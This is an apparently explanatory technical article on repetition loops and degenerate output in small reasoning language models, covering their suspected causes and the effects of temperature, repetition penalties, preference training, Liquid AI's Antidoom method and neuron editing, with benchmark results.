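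More restating and backtracking in the training text may explain the difference (see "Loops that start when the next step is hard"), but long reasoning doesn't always lead to frequent loops. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, had statement loops on only 4.3% of LoopBench problems.

A small amount of added reinforcement learning made little difference to how often Phi-4-reasoning looped. The original model looped in 43% of its AIME replies, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the version with the added training, in 45%. On LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6, both looped on about 41–42% of problems. This is only one pair of models, and heavier training might have had a larger effect.

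In experiments by Luo and colleagues, reinforcement learning quickly shortened the replies of small models that had first trained on 128,000 long examples, and their accuracy rose. Models that had first trained on only 8,000 long examples continued to write longer replies and solve fewer problems than models that had skipped this training. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a reply that looped until it reached the 8,192-token limit without giving an answer received no reward.

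Fan and colleagues suspect that such rewards can also encourage aimless reasoning, because a model is not penalized for writing more as long as it ends with the right answer. They suggest that models distilled from these ones then learn to do the same. In their experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies made it much wordier, which supports only the claim about distillation.

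### Harder problems

To test the effect of difficulty, Pipis and colleagues ranked the AIME problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared loop rates under greedy decoding on the 20 easiest and the 20 hardest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its replies to the easy problems and 51% of those to the hard ones. Its average over all 60 problems was 30%, which implies a rate of about 26% on the middle 20, so the rate roughly doubled from each group to the next harder one.

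The two Phi-4 reasoning models showed the opposite pattern, with more loops on easy problems. They often looped after giving an answer, which they reached more often when the problem was easy. A loop therefore doesn't always mean that the problem was too hard.

The type of task can matter more than its difficulty. At a temperature of 0.6, the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62% of LoopBench problems, but on only about 7% of the AIME problems and 7.5% of the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA. One LoopBench problem asks for 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 decimal places by long division. Each step is simple, but the model has to do hundreds of them without losing its place. GSM8K problems are much shorter, so a model has far less opportunity to loop for this reason.

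### Problems with missing information

Fan and colleagues made three other sets of unanswerable questions besides the GSM8K problems with a missing number. The table gives the average reply length, in tokens, of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and of a reasoning model of the same size and family, distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Unanswerable problem | Instruction-trained model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
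| Story with a question from a different story | 128 | 921 |
| GSM8K problem with a number removed | 219 | 2,302 |
| Competition problem with a condition removed | 525 | 9,876 |
| Formula with undefined variables | 285 | 12,911 |

The reasoning model wrote by far its longest replies to the formulas, although they should have been easy to dismiss, since nobody can work out the value of ln(a + b) without knowing a and b. The extra text was of little use. The reasoning model pointed out that information was missing in 42% of its replies to the formulas and 25% of its replies to the GSM8K problems, compared with 44% for the instruction-trained model on both.

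Much of the extra text was second thoughts. When a GSM8K problem lacked a number, the reasoning model's average reply grew from about 13 paragraphs to 55. The average reply also used "but" 40 times instead of about once, and words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 38 times instead of less than once.

The instruction-trained model wrote slightly less when a problem was missing a number, so unanswerable problems don't always make a model ramble. But it didn't point out the missing number in more than half of its replies to the incomplete GSM8K problems. A definite answer to such a problem has to assume the missing number, and a reader who didn't notice the assumption would take the reply for an ordinary solution.

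## What reduces degenerate output, and what that shows about its causes

Each remedy for looping in small models targets a different supposed cause. Raising the temperature changes how the software picks tokens, a repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and further training or editing changes the model itself. If a remedy works, its target was probably part of the cause. What the model writes after the loop stops also matters, since it may be the right answer, a wrong one, or more text that makes no progress.

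Most of this evidence concerns loops. The main remedies for off-topic text after an answer are instruction training, a suitable prompt template and rules that make the stop token more probable (see "Off-topic text and missing instruction training").

### Raising the temperature

Greedy decoding seems to be only part of the cause of looping, because random sampling does not fully repair the output. Pipis and colleagues tested this with a version of their star-graph puzzle in which the training walks took the right branch 50% of the time, took a wrong one 20%, and jumped back to the start 30%. With greedy decoding, the trained model mostly went back and forth between the start and the root, and its accuracy was close to zero. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, it reached the goal in 72.25% of walks.

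But those walks averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times the 24.6 a model would need if it had learned the training walks perfectly. Such a model would also reach the goal nearly every time within the same token limit.

The extra steps come from a learning error that temperature does not correct. A model that can't tell the five branches apart gives each one a probability of about 14%, so it takes the right branch on roughly one in seven visits to the root instead of one in two. Random sampling lets it leave the loop, but it then finds the right branch only by chance. The ratio of 2.74 probably understates the effect, because the walks that ran out of tokens would have been longer if they had continued.

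By contrast, in the version of the puzzle where no choice is hard and small errors persist, the trained model averaged 29.56 steps at a temperature of 1, close to a perfect model's 29.92. Its accuracy rose from 44.43% under greedy decoding to about 99%. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the model's probabilities are nearly right and greedy decoding exaggerates small errors. Small reasoning models seem closer to the first version of the puzzle. At high temperatures, the two OpenThinker3 models hardly looped, but their replies were still much longer than their teacher's.

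Raising the temperature is also better at preventing a loop than at ending one. For the 60-token question in "Repeating the question", a probability of 99.9% per copied token leaves about a 6% chance of breaking off during each copy at T = 1. If each token has only one alternative, then at T = 0.67 the odds against that alternative rise from 999 to about 30,000, and the chance of breaking off falls to 0.2% per copy. Liquid AI, which develops small models that run on phones and laptops, reports significant looping at T = 0.67 in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) and gives the same reason.

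### Repetition penalties

With the standard repetition penalty, θ, a token that has already appeared in the text and has score z gets the new score

z′ = z / θ if z is positive, and z′ = z × θ if z is negative

A repetition penalty of 1 changes nothing. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or fifty times.

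A repetition penalty harms arithmetic because calculations have to reuse numbers. A model that has written "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" for the duck problem should start its next line with 9. Suppose that 9 has a score of 12, and that 8, which hasn't appeared yet, has a score of 10. Without a penalty, 9 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as 8. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the score of 9 to 10.9, which is still higher than that of 8. A penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 9.2, so greedy decoding picks 8 and the model writes "8 × 2 = 16". An evaluator would record a calculation mistake, although the model gave the right number a higher score before the penalty.

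The harm should be greatest in short solutions, because once every digit has appeared, the penalty divides all the digits' scores by the same number. This narrows the gaps between the scores, as a higher temperature would, but no longer changes their order.

Lazaridis and colleagues measured the harm on program code, which also has to repeat itself. They had Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, write the same long program 30 times at each penalty setting. With a penalty of 1.15, none of the 30 programs was corrupt. With 1.3, 22 ran to the token limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented code. For example, the model wrote "writable!", which doesn't exist, instead of "writeln!", a real command it had already used. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model wrote clean code at every setting. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the larger model scores the right command further above the alternatives,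 but they didn't measure this. If they are right, the small models that most need a penalty also produce corrupt output at lower penalties.

Tests by the Hugging Face user jiguack, reported in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, show both effects on mathematics. The tests ran Qwen3.5-9B, which is slightly too large to count as small here, on 153 competition problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Without a penalty, 48.4% of the replies looped. A penalty of 1.10 cut this to 12.4% and raised accuracy from 55.6% to 63.4%. In a problem-by-problem count, apparently under slightly different settings, the penalty corrected 21 wrong answers but made 10 right answers wrong. According to jiguack, the penalty typically does harm by keeping the model from stating a conclusion. In mathematics, the conclusion is usually a number that the model has already written.

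In that test, the loop rate fell by 36 points but accuracy rose by only about eight, so many of the replies that stopped looping were still wrong. The penalty blocks copying, so its success confirms that copying sustains loops. However, the penalty doesn't supply the step the model was missing when the loop began.

Strong settings against repetition can also replace a loop with off-topic text. In the forum post *How to prevent degenerate output?*, nbroad shared a model's reply to a problem about a rocket's height. The model subtracted 30 metres from 50, chose option C, added that the correct answer was D, and then produced a long string of code fragments, symbols and words from many languages. The output "got a lot better" when nbroad lowered both the temperature and the repetition penalty. Because both changed together, either could have been responsible. Another user suspected a fault in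 the software that splits text into tokens. But high settings of both make unlikely tokens more likely, and one unlikely token can lead to more.

### Settings that Qwen recommends

Alibaba's Qwen team tells users not to use greedy decoding when Qwen3 writes out long reasoning, because it can cause "endless repetitions". The team recommends a temperature of 0.6 instead.

For most reasoning tasks with the newer Qwen3.5 models, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5, with the standard repetition penalty off. This presence penalty works like the repetition rule that Hewitt and colleagues gave Llama 2, which took 1.5 points off the score of every token already in the reply. In its description of the 4-billion-parameter version, Qwen adds that a higher presence penalty, up to 2, can reduce endless repetition but may cause the model to mix languages and perform slightly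 worse. For precise coding, Qwen sets the presence penalty to zero, which fits the Gemma results. It gives no separate setting for arithmetic, although tokens must recur there as they do in code.

Qwen says that even with these recommended settings, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, is "more prone to entering thinking loops" than the others, and suggests that users watch the output as it arrives and interrupt it if necessary. Long working is off by default in this model but on in the 4-billion-parameter one. Newer small models may behave better, but the first open Qwen4 model, which 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) dates to 4 December 2026, has 35 billion parameters and so can't show whether they do.

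### Penalising repetition during training

In 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, which teaches the model itself to avoid repetition. Besides raising the probability of the actual next token x, it lowers that of every token c that has already appeared in the passage, unless c is x:

loss = −log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over those earlier tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A wrongly repeated token adds 2.3α to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 90%, and 0.1α at 10%. Because x is exempt, the model isn't penalised for writing "9" again where the training text repeats it. A penalty applied during generation can't make that distinction, because there is no training text to show which next token is right.

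A second version of the method penalised repeated n-grams in text the model had generated. Liquid AI's recent methods also train on the model's own repetitive output, but they use preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two continuations.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a post from January 2026, describes how the company reduced loops in a reasoning model with 1.2 billion parameters. The developers first trained the model on text that included worked reasoning, then on sample solutions. For preference training, they had the model write six replies to each prompt, one with greedy decoding and five with random sampling. Another language model scored the replies, and the developers used the one with the highest score as the preferred reply. For the rejected reply, they used one that looped, regardless of its score, or the one with the lowest score if none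 looped.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, and early in it the developers also penalised repeated n-grams. The table shows the share of replies that looped after each stage, on a set of prompts the company considers representative.

| Stage of training | Looping replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Text that included worked reasoning | 15.74 |
| Sample solutions | 14.98 |
| Preference training | 4.32 |
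| Reinforcement learning | 0.36 |

Sample solutions barely changed the rate, although they presumably contained no endless loops. The rate dropped sharply when the model trained on its own replies, including its failures. This supports the view that ordinary training causes loops partly because it never tests a model on its own writing. The figures don't show how much the n-gram penalty contributed, because rewarding correct answers also discourages replies that loop until they are cut off.

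An outside test supports the low final rate. Lazaridis and colleagues gave two models prompts from a collection Liquid AI had assembled to provoke loops, at a temperature close to zero. Their program found loops in 27 of 4,992 replies from LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, about 0.5%, and in 200 of 1,782 replies from Qwen3.5-4B, about 11%. The smaller model looped about a twentieth as often, so a model of its size does not have to loop often.

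### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI's newer method, Antidoom, changes the model's preferences at a single point in each looping reply:

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program looks for a passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.
3. The program finds the first token of the first repeat and marks it as rejected.
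4. It takes the model's own most probable alternatives at that point, removes fragments and symbols, and keeps up to 20 as preferred tokens.
5. Training raises the preferred tokens relative to the rejected one and holds the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

Suppose a model working on the duck problem writes "Wait, let me check the eggs" over and over. The second "Wait" becomes the rejected token, and the preferred tokens might include "So", "Each" and "9". Using up to 20 preferred tokens makes the training less likely to replace one overused word with another.

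Antidoom reduced the share of looping replies from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. For the LFM model, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

Liquid AI suggests that loops begin when an uncertain model defaults to words that it overuses. In the LFM model, the most common token at the start of a loop was "the" (11.4% of loops), followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" (2.5% to 4.5% each). These five tokens started only about a quarter of the loops, and "the" is common in any English text, so the uncertainty seems to matter more than the particular words. Liquid AI also found that new tokens can start loops after a first round of training, and it recommends a second round to deal with them.

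Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 400 new prompts. By Liquid AI's definition of a loop, the original model looped on 181 of them and the retrained model on none. But only 68 of the retrained model's replies to those 181 prompts ended before the 4,000-token limit. The other 113 reached it, either because they needed more tokens or because they went off track without repeating text exactly.

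This is roughly what the hard-step explanation predicts. The student model in "Loops that start when the next step is hard" gave restating a fact a higher probability than any of five calculations, which were about equally likely. If training makes restating less likely than the calculations, greedy decoding picks a calculation instead and the loop disappears. But the model still can't identify the right calculation, so it has a one-in-five chance of picking it.

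Antidoom also shows how important the start of a loop is. It trains the model only at the first repeat, and if that repeat never happens, self-reinforcement cannot begin.

Training with this method has to stop early. Liquid AI stopped when the preferred tokens beat the rejected one in about 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. When Lazaridis and colleagues let training run to the end, 26 of 400 replies looped and the model's GSM8K score fell from 88.2% to 15.4%. The method also failed on Gemma 4 E4B, which looped in 18 of 96 replies both before and after training. It had produced only about 2,000 examples for that model, a tenth of the number for Qwen3.5-4B.

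### Ability that the loops had hidden

Liquid AI reports that both models' benchmark scores rose after Antidoom, and attributes the LFM model's improvement entirely to fewer loops. It argues that the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming, so the model must already have been able to produce the answers.

The effect of temperature supports this. Before Antidoom, the LFM model scored higher as the temperature rose and its loops became rarer. Afterwards, it did best close to greedy decoding and got worse at a temperature of 1. Randomness therefore seems to have helped this model mostly by preventing loops. If it had mainly helped the model explore different solutions, higher temperatures should still have improved its scores after the loops were gone.

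Reducing loops from 10.2% to 1.4% of replies could raise accuracy on the same prompts by at most 8.8 percentage points, and only if every reply that stopped looping had been wrong and became right.

GSM8K scores don't follow the loop rate closely either. In tests by Lazaridis and colleagues, Antidoom raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 88.2% to 89.8%, while another method, which changed 100 of the model's neurons, raised it to 95.2%. Yet on a separate set of 400 prompts, the second method left 104 loops and Antidoom left none. The GSM8K problems may have caused few loops to begin with, but it is still hard to attribute every gain to the removal of loops.

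More detailed evidence comes from jiguack, who used Antidoom's training method on Qwen3.5-9B and first reported that accuracy rose from 61% to 75% on 100 problems. In August 2026, jiguack withdrew that result because 70 of the problems had supplied training examples, and tested the model again on the 153 problems that had supplied none. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.0%. This gain of 13.8 points is close to the original 14, so the overlap had inflated the scores more than the improvement. The gain is also larger than the variation between training runs, since two runs with identical settings had scored 66% and 72% on a set of 100 problems.

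The new tests also ruled out compression of the model's working memory, where the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, as a cause of the loops. The loop rate was 48.4% with or without compression, so jiguack withdrew the claim that compression was to blame. jiguack also withdrew a claim that the training did nothing or did harm when that memory was larger, because the effect was the same at both sizes.

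With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 86.9% of the problems and the original 72.5%. The retrained model solved 25 problems that the original did not, and missed three that the original solved. Its replies were about half as long on average. Part of this reduction in length isn't reflected in accuracy, because in 18 replies the original model had found the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until the limit, in one case writing the same 228 words 71 times.

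The most direct test left the model unchanged. When the model finished its working or ran out of tokens, the software inserted the beginning of a final-answer line, and the model only had to fill in the value. On 49 AIME problems, the number of correct answers rose from 27 to 35, and no correct answer became wrong. All eight new correct answers came from replies that had reached the token limit without giving a final answer. The model had therefore done enough work to answer about a third of the 22 problems it had failed. On most of the others, it now gave a wrong number close to the right one.

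jiguack also found a scoring error that favoured replies without an answer. The correct answer to one problem was the word "east", which the scoring program deleted while tidying up the text. It then compared each reply with a blank. The original model never finished and got the point, while the retrained models answered "East" and didn't. The error could affect only four of the 153 problems, but it hid precisely the kind of failure that the test was meant to measure.

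### Editing a few neurons

Antidoom makes small changes to many of a model's parameters. Lazaridis and colleagues instead made large changes to very few parameters in four instruction-trained Gemma 4 models. They asked the models for long lists of facts, such as the episodes of a television series or the 88 constellations. When listing the constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 entries right, then filled the remaining 41 with "Volans" while still numbering them correctly.

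The researchers recorded each model while it was looping and estimated how much each neuron in certain layers raised or lowered the probability of the repeated token. They then switched off, reversed or amplified the most likely candidates and generated whole replies to see which change worked best. They ended up changing two neurons in E2B, three of 430,080 in E4B and 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model. In the 26-billion-parameter model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, they switched off three of the 3,840 subnetworks.

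With the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 replies in a test that used new random seeds, reworded prompts and two new lists. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where loops fell from 18 to 2 of 96 replies and the edit did better than five random edits of the same size. For the 26-billion-parameter model, the drop from 9 to 6 could be chance. The most striking early result, from reversing one neuron in E2B, held up poorly. The reversal had removed all 13 loops from the 128 replies that the researchers used to choose it, but in the new test it removed five loops and caused three.

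These results don't identify a single part of the model that produces loops. The rankings of neurons differed greatly from one loop to another, even with the same prompt. In E2B, three layers produced the repeated constellation name, and disabling a particular component in any one of them almost eliminated the name at that point. But after neurons in those layers were edited, the model settled on another constellation. Editing earlier layers did work, although the main neuron there changed the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001 at any one point. Its influence apparently built up over hundreds of tokens.

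The four models differed most when the token limit was between 4,000 and 8,000. The edited E2B and E4B ended at least 46 of 48 replies on their own. The two larger models often stopped repeating text word for word but kept correcting themselves until they reached the limit. The table shows how the models' replies to three difficult prompts ended, with 48 replies per row.

| Model | Exact or list loop | Endless self-correction | Ended on its own |
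|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26 billion, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31 billion, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31 billion, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Both models looped less after the edit, but fewer of their replies ended. The 31-billion-parameter model generated thousands of tokens about the title of one episode, repeatedly proposing and rejecting it. Lazaridis and colleagues think the models couldn't recall the facts, which this kind of edit can't supply, but they haven't established that as the cause. If they're right, the missing facts caused the repetition, much as a missing step can cause a loop in a word problem.

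A list can end and still be wrong or incomplete, so the smaller models' better record doesn't show greater knowledge. On the new prompts with complete answer lists, E2B gave 79.5% of the correct items before the edit and 69.5% after it.

The researchers also tried to stop the self-correction itself by switching off the parts of the 26-billion-parameter model that were most active during it. The late exact loops disappeared, but the model began to fail on prompts it had handled well, and it looped on five of eight attempts to list the original Pokémon. The model apparently uses some of the same parts for useful checking.
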